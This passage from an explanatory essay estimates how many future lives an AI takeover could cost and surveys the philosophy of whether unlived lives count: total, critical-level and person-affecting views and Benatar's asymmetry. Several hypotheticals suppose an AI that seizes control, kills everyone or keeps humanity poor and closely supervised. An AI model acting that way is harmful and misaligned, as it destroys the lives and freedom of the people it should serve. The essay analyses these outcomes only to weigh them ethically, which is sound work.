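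People would have to leave the Earth for the total to be much larger than this. Bostrom's 10³⁵ is the number of human lives the reachable universe could hold if each star system supported an average of a billion lives per century. His 10⁵⁸ allows for minds running on computers, which would need far less energy than bodies. Whether such lives would make up for lost human ones is a separate question. Newberry makes a similar calculation for the Solar System alone. The Sun gives off about two billion times the energy that sustains life on Earth, so it could support some 20 quintillion people, or roughly 10²⁷ lives over 2.5 billion years.

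Bostrom's two figures count lives that *could* exist. To estimate an expected loss, we have to multiply them by the probability that people ever settle space and fill it. Newberry argues that even someone who gives large-scale settlement of the Solar System a one in a million chance should expect 10²¹ future lives, a millionth of the 10²⁷ it could hold. Newberry also considers an extremely sceptical reader, who gives the Solar System a chance of 1 in 10,000 and rules out settlement beyond it. Newberry reports 10²⁸ expected lives for this case, but multiplying the stated figures gives only about 10²³.

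That error of a hundred thousand times doesn't change the conclusion in practice, which is a reason for caution about the method. Nobody has evidence that can distinguish a one in a million chance of filling the Solar System from a one in a trillion chance. Yet the expected count is 10²¹ with the first and 10¹⁵ with the second, and either is so large that everything known about births on Earth has little effect on the total.

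The number of future people also depends on how fast they settle space. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, people spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, populating each star as they reach it. Thorstad thinks it more plausible that settlers would stay on each new planet until it became crowded. He assumes they would stop for a thousand years every five light-years, which makes them 20 times slower. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the distance, so if stars are evenly spread, the slower settlers would have reached about one 8,000th as many by any given date.

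The *Doomsday Argument* is a more abstract reason to expect few future people. If everyone who will ever live were listed in order of birth, 90% of them would come after the first 10%, so you should doubt that you are extremely early. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and if 100 trillion more were to come, everyone alive today would be in roughly the first 0.1%. Newberry gives three replies. First, if you should also reason as though you were more likely to exist in a world with more people, this cancels the argument's effect. Second, the argument's own mathematics makes a huge total population unlikely but still gives an infinite average for that total. Third, the argument provides at most a starting guess, which other evidence can overturn. Philosophers still disagree about the argument, so it is a weak basis for raising or lowering a count of future people.

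### The chance that humanity would have ended anyway

Most of these counts are also too high because they leave out the *background risk*, which is the chance of humanity ending from other causes. If an AI didn't end humanity, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war might, and lives that would never have been lived anyway should not be counted as losses caused by the AI.

Thorstad includes it as follows. Let r be the chance that humanity goes extinct in any given century, and suppose it is always the same. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and the chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ. Ten billion people live 10¹², or a trillion, life-years per century. Over a million years, which is 10,000 centuries, the expected number of life-years is

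E[L] = 10¹² × Σ (1 − r)ⁱ, summed from i = 1 to 10,000.

Unless r is tiny, the sum is almost exactly (1 − r) ÷ r. With a 20% risk per century, the sum is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so humanity can expect 4 trillion more life-years. With a 1% risk, the sum is 99 and the total is 99 trillion life-years. With no risk, all 10,000 centuries count in full and the total is 10,000 trillion (10¹⁶) life-years. These totals equal 40 billion, 990 billion and 100 trillion lives of 100 years each.

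(The similar sum in the review of Ord's book counted the century of the disaster as a full one, so it came out one century higher than Thorstad's method would make it.)

If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction each century, it would have only about a 1% chance of lasting another 2,000 years, so how long the Earth stays habitable would hardly matter. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, which assumes a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, would fall to an expected 4 billion, fewer than are alive now. Thorstad still gets 4 × 10²⁵ expected lives for a galaxy full of people, but only because he generously assumes that it is full from the start. People would first have to survive long enough to settle it, and at this risk their chance of lasting even 10,000 years would be about two in ten billion.

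For AI, r should exclude the AI risk under study. Ord puts the risk this century at one in six from all causes and one in ten from AI. If the causes are independent, the combined risk from the others is about 7.4%. If that risk stayed the same every century and were all extinction risk, humanity could expect about 12.5 more centuries (0.926 ÷ 0.074) after escaping AI. At 10 billion lives per century, extinction by AI would prevent an expected 125 billion lives. This assumes that the danger from AI comes only once. If each later century brought a similar danger, r would return to one in six and the expected loss would be 50 billion lives.

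Thorstad points out that pessimism about the future in general weakens the case for protecting it. In his model, if people cut this century's risk by one percentage point and leave later risks unchanged, they gain 0.01 ÷ r expected centuries, where r is the risk per century. If r is 20%, that is a twentieth of a century, or 500 million lives. If r is 1%, it is a whole century, or 10 billion lives. The expected loss from AI takeover therefore still rises with the probability of takeover, but it falls with the probability of later catastrophes, because they leave less future to lose.

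Combining background risk with falling fertility reduces the count further. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of recovery to a steady 2 billion people added 2 trillion expected lives. With a background risk of 1% per century, it adds about 20 billion, and with a risk of 20% per century, it adds less than one billion. At these levels of risk, much of the expected loss is people who would have been born within the next few centuries.

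### Risk per century and risk over all time

Bostrom has argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives (10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸). Thorstad accepts this calculation but thinks it misleads because it hides what the cut would require.

*Per-century risk*, r, is the chance of catastrophe in a given century. *Cumulative risk* is the chance of at least one catastrophe over N centuries, which equals 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ if r stays constant. Even a small per-century risk makes catastrophe almost certain if N is large enough. At 1% per century, the cumulative risk over 10,000 years is already 63%.

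A 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk saves a 10⁻⁸ share of all the lives in the next billion years only if it reduces the cumulative risk over that whole period. Starting from near-certain extinction, people would have to raise humanity's chance of surviving ten million centuries to one in a hundred million. That requires a risk of about two in a million in each century, roughly 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this one. People alive today can probably do something about the dangers of the next few decades, but they have far less influence over what happens in the year 500,000.

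Bostrom's figure can be defended if the danger is concentrated in the present. If humanity gets through this period and is safe afterwards, averting one catastrophe now preserves all the lives that would follow, but if the danger never ends, it preserves only the lives that would be lived before the next catastrophe.

### If the danger is temporary

The *time of perils hypothesis* holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Ord supports it. Newberry thinks lasting safety is achievable and cites the tracking of dangerous asteroids as a case where people have already reduced a risk. Settling other planets could also help, since almost all known natural catastrophes are confined to the Earth.

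The hypothesis can have a large effect even if we aren't confident in it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 10% chance that it is 20% this century and zero for the rest of a million years. The first case contributes 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 expected centuries, and the second contributes 0.1 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 800. With 10 billion lives per century, the total is about 8 trillion lives, 200 times what a constant 20% risk would give.

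Newberry uses the same imbalance to defend the 100 trillion figure, despite accepting that the chance of extinction this century is probably between 1% and 20%. A near-term disaster can at worst reduce humanity's expected million years to nothing, while lasting safety could extend them to hundreds of millions. The average would fall below a million years only for someone extremely confident that humanity won't become safe.

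Thorstad doubts that such safety is likely. Keeping risk low would require every generation to make sacrifices, mostly for people it will never meet. People are often impatient and only moderately altruistic, and no generation can punish a later one for being reckless. Suppose the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, and this generation runs a risk of one in ten. Even if every later generation had zero risk, it would take about a hundred thousand of them to bring the average down to the target.

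The risk does have to fall a very long way. A drop from 20% to 0.1% would be a remarkable achievement, but it would leave about 10 trillion expected lives in the next million years, a tenth of the count with no risk. Newberry's argument still has force, because even a one in a hundred chance of near-perfect safety would add more expected lives than the whole of a future at 20% risk. Nobody has good evidence about whether that chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand, and this uncertainty affects the count more than anything the UN might change in its next projection.

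### The counts compared

The table lists the main counts, each with the assumption that affects it most. The last column multiplies each count by 2.5%, the chance of extinction implied by Greenblatt's figures and a 10% chance of takeover. Those inputs gave 410 million expected deaths, so expected unlived lives outnumber expected deaths in every row except the first. The column excludes births lost in a takeover with survivors. The last two rows have no entry because calculating one would require a probability that people, or digital minds, fill the reachable universe.

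| Future lives | Assumption that drives the count | Expected unlived lives at a 2.5% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 8.9 billion | Count only the United Nations projection of births from 2030 to 2100 | 220 million |
| 26 billion | Fertility settles at 1.66 and never recovers (Spears and colleagues) | 650 million |
| 40 billion | 10 billion people, 20% extinction risk every century (Thorstad) | 1 billion |
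| 125 billion | 10 billion people, Ord's non-AI risk of about 7% continues every century | 3 billion |
| 990 billion | 10 billion people, 1% extinction risk every century (Thorstad) | 25 billion |
| 8 trillion | 10 billion people, 10% chance that all risk disappears after this century | 200 billion |
| 100 trillion | 11 billion lives per century for a million years (Newberry) | 2.5 trillion |
| 500 trillion | A constant population for ten million years (Sagan) | 12.5 trillion |
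| 10¹⁶ | A billion people on Earth for a billion years (Bostrom) | 250 trillion |
| 10³⁵ | People settle the reachable universe (Bostrom) | – |
| 10⁵⁸ | Digital minds fill the reachable universe (Bostrom) | – |

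## Deciding whether never living is a harm, as dying is

Suppose an AI takeover kills a one-year-old girl, Ida, who would have had 80 more good years. It also kills a couple who would have conceived a son, Sam, a year later, and he would have had 80 good years too. The same amount of good life is lost in both cases, but Sam never exists, so it isn't obvious that the takeover harms him as well as Ida.

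Children like Sam would far outnumber children like Ida. About 130 million one-year-olds are alive today, while extinction at the end of 2029 would prevent some 8.9 billion births by 2100 alone. If never living harms Sam as dying harms Ida, most of extinction's victims would be people who never existed.

### Whether death harms Ida

The Greek philosopher Epicurus denied that death harms anyone. Suppose the AI kills Ida painlessly in her sleep. Epicurus held that everything good or bad for us lies in sensation, and the dead feel nothing, so being dead can't be bad for her. He also argued that there is no time at which death could harm her, because it hasn't happened while she is alive and she no longer exists once it has. These arguments concern only being dead, so a follower of Epicurus could still object to a takeover that caused terror and pain.

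In his essay *Death* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel rejected the idea that only what we feel can be bad for us. If a man's friends betray him behind his back, he is worse off even if he never finds out. If a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant, something terrible has happened to that adult, although the patient has no complaints. What makes these things misfortunes is the life the person could have had instead, and Nagel thought the same was true of death. On this *deprivation account*,

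Ida's loss = the value of the life she would have had − the value of the life she had.

Nagel didn't think the loss had to fall at a particular moment, because it comes from comparing two whole lives.

The size of the loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the AI would otherwise have kept Ida in miserable captivity, killing her deprives her of little, but the takeover as a whole still deprives her of 80 good years. *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, by the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2012), discusses an amputation that saves a patient's life. The patient is better off than if the surgeon had done nothing, but worse off than if the illness had never occurred.

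The Roman poet Lucretius, who followed Epicurus, compared the time after death with the time before birth. Nobody pities Ida for missing the billions of years before she was born, so by his reasoning nobody should pity her for missing the years after she dies.

Nagel replied that Ida could have died later than she did but couldn't have been born much earlier, because a child born in 1950 would have been somebody else. Frozen embryos weaken this reply, since a clinic can implant the same embryo now or decades from now. Derek Parfit pointed to a bias towards the future. He imagined waking in hospital, unable to remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or would have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope for the ten hours, because they would be over. This bias explains why people mind the years after death more than the years before birth, but it doesn't settle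 whether they are right to do so.

A simpler answer is that an earlier birth usually means an earlier death too. Ida would have gained nothing by being born in 1950 instead of recently if she lived to 81 either way. A late birth deprives her of something only if it makes her life shorter, as an early death does.

### How much a one-year-old loses

The deprivation account makes death in infancy one of the greatest losses. Ida loses 80 years, while a twenty-year-old who would also have lived to 81 loses 61. Yet many people think the twenty-year-old suffers the greater misfortune.

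McMahan's book *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) explains this with *time-relative interests*. A person's present stake in a future good depends on its size and on how closely they are tied, through things like memory, character and plans, to the person who would enjoy it. Ida will remember nothing of this year, has no plans, and can't imagine being thirty. McMahan asks readers to imagine being twenty with a disease that will kill them within about five years. A treatment would give them a long and happy life but wipe out their memories and radically change their personality. Many people would hesitate to take it, although it offers far more good years.

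Suppose, for illustration, that Ida's ties to her future are 30% as strong as an adult's. Her loss is then 0.3 × 80, or 24 adult-equivalent years, less than half the twenty-year-old's 61. Nobody knows how to measure such ties, so an estimate that uses this account should try several values. The discount applies only to Ida's own loss, not to her parents' grief.

On this account, injuring a baby can seem worse than killing her, which few people will accept. Suppose the takeover leaves Ida alive but with a permanent, painful injury. At age one she has only a weak interest in avoiding it, but the adult she becomes will have a strong one. If the AI kills her, that adult never exists and has no interests to frustrate.

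### Why Sam seems to lose nothing

Nagel's answer to Epicurus requires someone who lived and could have lived longer, which includes Ida but not Sam, who never lives. Nagel accepted this, and thought that never being born is not a misfortune for anyone. So it is consistent to say that a painless death harms Ida, although she never feels the loss, and that never living doesn't harm Sam, because there is no Sam to lose anything.

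Counting Sam as a victim would also produce far too many victims. In *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, Theron Pummer imagines Lucy, a woman who would have existed only if a couple had had sex at 11:39 one evening in a highly specific way. A minute later, a different sperm might have reached the egg and produced a different child. If never existing harms people, then for every ordinary birth, a vast number of possible siblings have lost everything. An estimate could count just one missing person for each missing birth, but that would give the number of missing lives without showing that anyone is worse off.

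### Whether living can be better for someone than never living

An easier question to start with is whether being born was better for Ida, who did exist, than never existing. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism* introduces the puzzle through the First World War. Without the war, different couples would have met and you would almost certainly not exist. If your life is good, perhaps the war was better for you, yet you wouldn't have been worse off without it, because you wouldn't have existed.

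Parfit and the philosopher John Broome both thought this made the comparison impossible. Applied to Ida, Broome's argument is:

1. Suppose it is better for Ida to live than never to have lived.
2. Then if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her.
3. But if she had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for".
4. So it could not have been worse for her, and the supposition is false.

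The argument applies equally to terrible lives, so if it is sound, a life of unbroken torment isn't worse for the person living it than never existing.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2012), in *Better to be than not to be?*, reject premise 2. They argue that "better for" is a relation between two states of affairs and a person, and that it holds only if all three exist. States of affairs are abstract, so they can exist even if they never come about, and Ida exists too. It can therefore be true that living is better for her than never living, and that never living *is* worse for her. It doesn't follow that it *would have been* worse for her if she had never lived, because then she wouldn't have existed.

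This breaks with the way people normally talk. If exercise is better for me than sitting still, then sitting still would be worse for me if I did it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept this drawback. They also reject the idea that people who never exist have a wellbeing of zero, which could then be compared with Ida's, because they say that having any level of wellbeing requires existing.

Without two levels of wellbeing to compare, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz need another way to decide which state is better for Ida. They propose a guardian angel who cares only about her. The angel would choose to bring her into existence if her life would be good, but not if it would be terrible. More formally, one state is better for a person than another if we ought to prefer it for that person's sake. They admit that "for her sake" may already mean "because it is better for her", which would make the definition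 circular. The angel's refusal of a terrible life also seems more certain than its choice of a good one, because if it left Ida out of existence, there would be nobody it had wronged.

Even if this defence succeeds, it doesn't make Sam a victim. If he had lived, living would have been better for him than never existing. But he never lives, so that relation never holds, and his non-existence isn't worse for him.

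Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert offer an analysis that could include Sam. On their account, which Pummer also discusses, "this is better for Sam than that" compares two descriptions of how things could go for him. One is the life in which he is born, goes to school and so on, and the other is a *null life*, in which he is never born. Sam doesn't have to exist for these descriptions to be compared. Some statements about people who never exist do seem to work in this way. It is true that if Ida had never been born, she would not have caught measles, although there would have been no Ida to stay healthy.

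This answers Broome's argument but doesn't show that living is better than never living. Greaves and Cusbert conclude only that logic and grammar don't settle the question. Someone still has to judge whether a null life ranks below a good life or whether the two can't be ranked.

Pummer's own argument compares two nearly identical cases in which a developing brain is destroyed after existing for one second. In the first, the brain has just enough mental capacity to be a person, so someone exists for a second, dies and loses 80 good years. In the second, it falls just short, so nobody ever exists. If never existing can't be worse for anyone, the first case contains an enormous loss to someone and the second contains none. The gap is even larger if the missing life would have lasted 1,080 years. Pummer finds this implausible and concludes that never existing must also be worse for the person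 who would have existed in the second case, though he notes that not everyone shares his intuition.

Time-relative interests offer another way to close most of the gap between dying and never living. A one-second-old person with barely any mind has almost no ties to their future, so dying harms them very little. The gap could widen again if the lost life were longer, but the person's ties to a future of a thousand years would probably be even weaker. Pummer's case also includes a brain that nearly became a person, and nothing like that exists for Sam when his parents die.

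Pummer is attracted to the idea that people like Sam exist in some sense, as *merely possible persons* who never live a concrete life. The philosopher Ingmar Persson also argues that non-existence can be worse for such beings. *Persson's merely possible persons*, a reply to him, contends that his argument is invalid and has false premises, and that a valid version would still have highly problematic premises. Accepting that billions of people exist without ever living seems a large commitment to make just to be able to say that Sam is harmed.

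### A benefit that isn't an improvement

Someone who accepts Broome's argument can still hold, as McMahan does, that living can be *good* for Sam without being *better* for him than never living. On this view, if the good things in Sam's life outweigh the bad, causing him to exist benefits him, but failing to do so doesn't harm him. Parfit took a similar position.

McMahan thinks the benefits of being brought into existence probably count for less than benefits to people who will exist anyway. Suppose we can either extend a future person's life from 60 years to 80 or arrange for someone who will live to 80 to be born instead of someone who will live to 60. Either choice adds 20 years of life. But if we don't extend the future person's life, that person can complain of dying 20 years early, whereas the shorter-lived person born in place of the longer-lived one can't complain, since the alternative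 was not to exist.

The fallback still affects choices between saving and creating lives. Nearly everyone would rather give a twenty-year-old 60 more years than create someone who will live for 60. But McMahan also considers a choice between creating someone who will live to 80 and giving an existing person two more years. If the years are equally good, creating the new person is better unless each year of the new life counts for less than one fortieth as much as a year added to the existing person's life.

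One could avoid this by saying that we have no reason to create a happy person, only a reason to create the happier of two people if one of them will exist anyway. McMahan thinks most people believe something like this, and he finds it puzzling. Someone who picks the best apples on a tree needn't pick as many as possible, but someone with no reason to pick apples has no reason to pick better ones. He tries to turn the puzzle into a proof but concedes that the proof may fail, because comparisons between populations of different sizes may be imprecise. The puzzle is still a problem for anyone who says that Sam's 80 good years count for nothing.

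### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar goes further and argues that Sam is better off never living. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he compares pain and pleasure in two situations:

| | Sam lives | Sam never lives |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

The absence of pain is good, Benatar says, even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. Never living therefore has an advantage over living when it comes to pain and no disadvantage when it comes to pleasure. If every life contains some pain, coming into existence is always a harm. Each unlived life in the estimate would then be a harm avoided, and the 8.9 billion missing births would count in favour of extinction. (The takeover would still do Ida and everyone else it killed a terrible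 wrong.)

His best evidence is that we feel sorry for people suffering on a distant island, but if we learn that an island is uninhabited, we don't feel sorry for the happy islanders who might have lived there. His asymmetry would explain this difference.

The right-hand column uses two standards. The absence of pain counts as good even though nobody benefits, but the absence of pleasure counts as bad only if somebody is deprived of it. If benefits and losses must belong to someone who exists, neither absence matters when Sam never lives. If they don't have to, his missing pleasure can be bad just as his missing pain can be good. Benatar needs a reason for treating the two absences differently, and our indifference to empty islands may show only that it is hard to grieve when there is no particular person to grieve for.

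McMahan tests the view that pleasures can't make up for pains in deciding whether someone should be born. He imagines two couples and enough birth control for only one. The first couple's child would live for about two years in unremitting pain. The second couple's child would live happily for more than 80 years but suffer slightly more pain in total. The view implies that the second couple should get the birth control and the first couple's child should be born. McMahan doubts that even Benatar could accept this.

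A defender could reply that pleasures count when we compare one life with another, but not when we compare a life with no life. But that brings back the puzzle about the apples. More plausibly, the good in a life can cancel the bad, at least when we decide whether creating that life would be wrong. If so, Sam's birth wouldn't have harmed him, though it doesn't follow that never existing harms him.

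### What each answer costs

Holden Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"* is a dialogue between his utilitarian and non-utilitarian selves. The utilitarian supposes that humanity has a 1% chance of a future containing 10¹⁸ people, which gives 10¹⁶ expected lives. Reducing extinction risk by 1 in 100 million would then help 100 million people in expectation. A very ambitious donor might prevent 10,000 deaths today, so choosing to prevent those deaths instead would mean valuing present people more than 10,000 times as much as future ones.

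The non-utilitarian answers that raising the chance that someone exists doesn't benefit them, so Sam doesn't count. But he cares about climate change, and climate policies also affect who is born. He therefore settles on the view that it is good if future people are better off, but adding people with reasonably good lives is neither good nor bad.

The utilitarian then describes three worlds, scoring lives out of ten:

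- World A has 5 billion people at 8.
- World B has 5 billion people at 8.1 and another 5 billion at 7.
- World C has 10 billion people at 8.

B seems better than A, because the first 5 billion are better off and the added people are supposed to make no difference. C seems better than B, because half the people gain a point and the other half lose only a tenth of a point. So C should be better than A. But the first 5 billion have lives at 8 in both A and C, so only the extra people can make C better. The non-utilitarian can avoid this conclusion by denying that "better than" is transitive when the population changes, but that is a strange thing to deny.

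He also has trouble with risk. Suppose humanity's future has a 99% chance of being a huge flourishing civilisation and a 1% chance of being an equally huge dystopia whose people wish they had never existed. If the good lives count for nothing and the terrible ones count against the future, he should hope for extinction. To avoid that, he has to give the flourishing civilisation at least about 1% as much weight as the dystopia (0.01 ÷ 0.99).

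If Sam's life counts in full, the utilitarian has to prefer a world where 10¹⁸ people suffer horribly to one where 10¹⁸ people flourish, provided the first also has enough extra people whose lives are just worth living. He accepts this because every other theory he knows of also has some implausible result. The non-utilitarian says he feels tricked, and that he never set out to improve the world by making more people. He wonders whether extra lives matter only up to a point. The utilitarian objects that once something counts as a benefit, enough of it can outweigh anything else.

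Karnofsky ends up between the two. If he had $1 billion to give away, he would spend a sizeable part of it on reducing existential risk, but probably not most of it, if these were the only arguments for doing so. He also thinks the danger from AI is large and neglected enough to deserve attention even if unborn people count for nothing.

### How Sam's absence can matter without harming him

The utilitarian's argument about the three worlds doesn't depend on anyone being harmed by never living. It compares worlds, and one world might be worse than another without being worse for any particular person.

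Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe a choice between creating people with excellent lives and creating different people with hellish ones. An AI that has taken over could face this choice when it creates the next generation of humans. Suppose everyone alive now would fare equally well either way. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If living also can't be better or worse for someone than never living, the hellish future is no worse than the excellent one. Hardly anyone could believe that, so at least one of these two claims must be false.

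Parfit and Broome give up the person-affecting view, so they can say that a world without Sam is worse, though not worse for him. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz keep a looser version, first proposed by Nils Holtug, which requires only that the better outcome *would* be better for someone if one of the two outcomes came about. Sam's case meets this requirement, because if he had lived, living would have been better for him. *Persson's merely possible persons* likewise concludes that we can make sense of obligations about having children without treating people who never exist as victims.

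These positions allow Sam's absence to make the outcome worse, but they don't prove that it does. Someone could still count hellish lives but not good ones (the procreation asymmetry), or add up all wellbeing, including Sam's (the total view). McMahan finds it appalling that an incalculable number of people might never enjoy the goods of life and that the world might be left with no consciousness at all. Many people share that reaction, though it may be partly about the end of art, knowledge and everything else people have built.

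The estimate should therefore count Ida's lost years as a harm to her, with or without a discount for her age, and list Sam's separately as a loss of value that harms nobody. Killing Ida is so wrong partly because of what it does to her, and that can't be a reason to bring Sam into existence. His 80 years could still count for a great deal, but how much they count has to depend on a judgement about which worlds are better, not on how bad Ida's death is.

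## Deciding how much an unlived life counts

If Sam's absence can make the world worse without harming anyone, the estimate needs a number for how much worse. Philosophers have proposed several rules for finding one. To compare them, give each whole life a score for how well it goes. Zero is the point at which a life stops being worth living, and Sam's 80 good years score 50. (The units are arbitrary.)

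Every rule for counting unlived lives has some consequence that most people find hard to accept. Greaves's *Population axiology* describes a series of proofs that no ranking of populations can satisfy a full set of principles that each look compelling alone. Choosing a theory therefore seems to mean choosing "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up".

### Counting every good life in full

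On the *total view*, the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing. Sam's unlived life counts for 50 points, as much as 50 points lost by people who already exist, however many other people there are. If extinction prevented 30 billion lives like his, the loss from unlived lives would be 1.5 trillion points.

The main drawback of the total view is that it leads to what Parfit named the *repugnant conclusion*. Ten billion people with lives at 50 have 500 billion points between them. 600 billion people with lives at 1, barely worth living, have 600 billion points, so on the total view their population is better. Parfit imagined such people as never suffering but having nothing except "muzak and potatoes". An AI that had taken over might be able to create a population like this, and on the total view that would be better than a free and flourishing humanity of ten billion.

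Some philosophers accept the conclusion and argue that our dislike of it comes from unreliable intuitions. Greaves notes that accepting it and its close relatives is a way out of all the impossibility proofs at once. Others keep the total view but change how they score lives. Mogensen describes a version with separate scores for higher goods, such as understanding and creativity, and lower ones, such as simple pleasures. This version compares higher goods first, so no amount of simple pleasure can make up for losing them. In its simplest form, though, it makes the slightest gain in higher goods worth any loss of lower ones.

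### Setting the bar above zero

*Critical-level views* subtract a fixed amount from the score of each added life. If the critical level is 20, Sam's life, which scores 50, counts as 30, and 30 billion lives like his count as 900 billion points. The subtraction doesn't reduce the loss when an existing person dies, because that person has been born either way.

With the level set at 20, a life at 1 counts as −19, so no number of muzak lives can outweigh a flourishing population. But a life at 21 counts as +1, and enough lives at 21 can outweigh a flourishing population. Whether that is acceptable depends on how good a life at 21 is, which is a reason to set the level high. But a high level makes a different problem worse. Adding 1,000 mildly happy people at 10 lowers the total by 10,000 points, while adding 100 people in torment, at −50, lowers it by only 7,000. This view therefore implies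 that it would be better to add the tormented people, which philosophers call the *sadistic conclusion*.

The *average view* also has this problem. On that view, an added life improves the world only if it raises the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Greaves and Ord point out in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that living standards have risen, so further generations at today's level would raise the average and their absence would be a loss. But the view also implies that if everyone were in agony, adding children in slightly milder agony would be an improvement. Most philosophers find this absurd. Mogensen and his colleagues found that members of the public tended to judge such additions good when comparing concrete populations, but not when asked about the principle in the abstract.

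### Neutrality about making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we want to make people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". If he is right, Sam's unlived life and the other 30 billion each have a weight of zero.

In practice, people often treat adding new lives to the world as neutral. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, quotes John Broome's example of road safety. When engineers prevent a fatal crash, the person they save may have children and grandchildren, and the combined wellbeing of all their descendants will usually be much greater than that person's own. Nobody includes those descendants when deciding whether a crash barrier is worth its price. Broome finds this neutrality intuitive too, but he has argued for years that it can't be right.

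In his objection, he first supposes that "neutral" means a world with Sam is exactly as good as a world without him. Then a world where Sam's life scores 5 and one where it scores 50 are both as good as the world without him, and so as good as each other. But the world where his life scores 50 is plainly better.

A defender can say instead that the worlds with and without Sam can't be ranked precisely, so neither is better and they aren't equal either. That avoids the contradiction but leads to another difficulty, which a simple example shows:

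| | Ida | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 50 | Never lives |
| World 2 | 50 | 10 |
| World 3 | 40 | 40 |

World 2 only adds Sam, so by neutrality it isn't worse than World 1. World 3 is better than World 2, since it has more wellbeing, shared equally. So World 3 can't be worse than World 1 either, even though Ida has lost 10 points and the only other change is the supposedly neutral addition of Sam. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because the added life cancels out a real loss. By this reasoning, an AI that made everyone alive worse off but added billions of people with decent lives might not have made the world worse.

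Greedy neutrality can cancel gains as well. Suppose someone thinks humanity's survival is good for a reason other than the number of happy people, such as the value of art. Mogensen points out that survival would also bring billions of births, and if those are greedily neutral, they could cancel that value. Someone who accepts neutrality may then be unable to say that survival is better than extinction, even if every future life would be good.

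### The non-identity problem

A person-affecting view supports neutrality, because nobody is worse off if Sam is never born. But such a view has trouble even when the number of future people is fixed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains. Even a short delay in conception would probably produce a different child. So if a policy changes where people work, whom they meet or when they go to bed, then after a few generations nearly everyone alive will be someone who would not otherwise have existed. Parfit asked how many of us would still have been born if nobody had invented railways or cars.

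In Parfit's best-known example, a community uses up its natural resources. Life is slightly better for the next two centuries and then becomes much worse, though still worth living. The people who live in the worse times can't complain that conservation would have made them better off, because they would never have existed if the community had conserved. The policy isn't worse for any of them, so on a person-affecting view there seems to be nothing wrong with it. Parfit thought such a great fall in the quality of life must give us some reason against the policy.

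The problem matters most for a takeover that people survive. Suppose AI takes control in 2030 and keeps people poor and closely supervised, so that lives in 2150 score 10 instead of 50. Almost nobody alive in 2150 would have been born without the takeover, so a strict person-affecting estimate would put their loss at zero. On the total view, the loss is 40 points per person if the same number of people would have lived either way.

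A few philosophers accept such results. David Boonin argues that depletion seems wrong only because we confuse it with ordinary cases, in which a poor quality of life means somebody has been made worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who have had this distinction clearly in mind for decades still think depletion is wrong. Another response is the rule that puzzled McMahan, that we should prefer the happier of two possible people, but only if one or the other will exist anyway. This rule applies to the people of 2150 if the population would be the same size either way, but it gives no weight to the 30 billion lives lost through extinction, because nobody takes their place.

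### Children born over the next 20 years

Person-affecting views also need a rule for whose interests matter. Suppose a government must choose in December 2026 between developing AI fast and developing it slowly, and the fast option would lead to an AI killing everyone at the end of 2046. At the UN's projected rate of about 134 million births a year, about 2.7 billion children would be born before then, and all of them would die before the age of 21.

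*Presentism* counts only people alive when the decision is made. On this view, none of the 2.7 billion children count in 2026, so the government could ignore their deaths. If it faced the same decision in 2046, they would all count. It is hard to see why killing a ten-year-old should matter less because someone set it in motion before she was born. Greaves knows of few, if any, serious defenders of presentism.

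*Necessitarianism* counts people who will exist whichever option is chosen, including babies already in the womb but few children conceived much later. Fast AI development would change jobs, house moves and relationships, so within a few years mostly different children would be born under the two options. Necessitarianism would therefore also leave out nearly all of the 2.7 billion. If the government made the decision on the last day of 2046 instead, they would all exist whichever option it chose, so they would all count.

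*Actualism* counts everyone who ever actually lives, so its verdict depends on what the government does. If the government chooses slow development, the children born under that policy count, including those born after 2046, and their long lives favour slow development. If it chooses fast development, the children who count are the ones the AI kills. Most of them would never have existed under the slow policy, so their short lives count in favour of the fast one. Greaves objects that whether one outcome is better than another shouldn't depend on which one happens.

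Most people probably want to count the 2.7 billion children as full victims of the AI, whenever they were born, without counting the children who would otherwise have been born after 2046, but none of these rules does that.

### Frick's conditional reasons

That combination resembles the *procreation asymmetry*, the claim that we have strong reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a happy one just because it would be happy. This intuition is common but hard to justify, because its defenders must explain why a child's future misery is a reason against having her if her future happiness isn't a reason in favour.

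Frick answers by comparing having children with making promises. If I promise to meet you, I have a reason to turn up. But I have no reason to make promises just so that I can keep them. My reason is to ensure that if I make a promise, I keep it, and I can do that either by keeping the promise or by not making one.

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional. If we create someone, her life should go well. Creating a miserable child violates this requirement, while creating a happy child and creating nobody both satisfy it. He thinks other philosophers are wrong to treat wellbeing as something to be promoted, so that more of it is always better. He claims that his approach also deals with the non-identity problem because, on his view, someone who is going to have a child either way has reason to have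 the one whose life will go better.

This approach would let the government count the 2.7 billion children in advance. If they are going to exist, it has reason to make sure that nobody kills them, but it has no such reason for children who are never conceived. Frick still thinks extinction matters, because he thinks humanity has value of its own.

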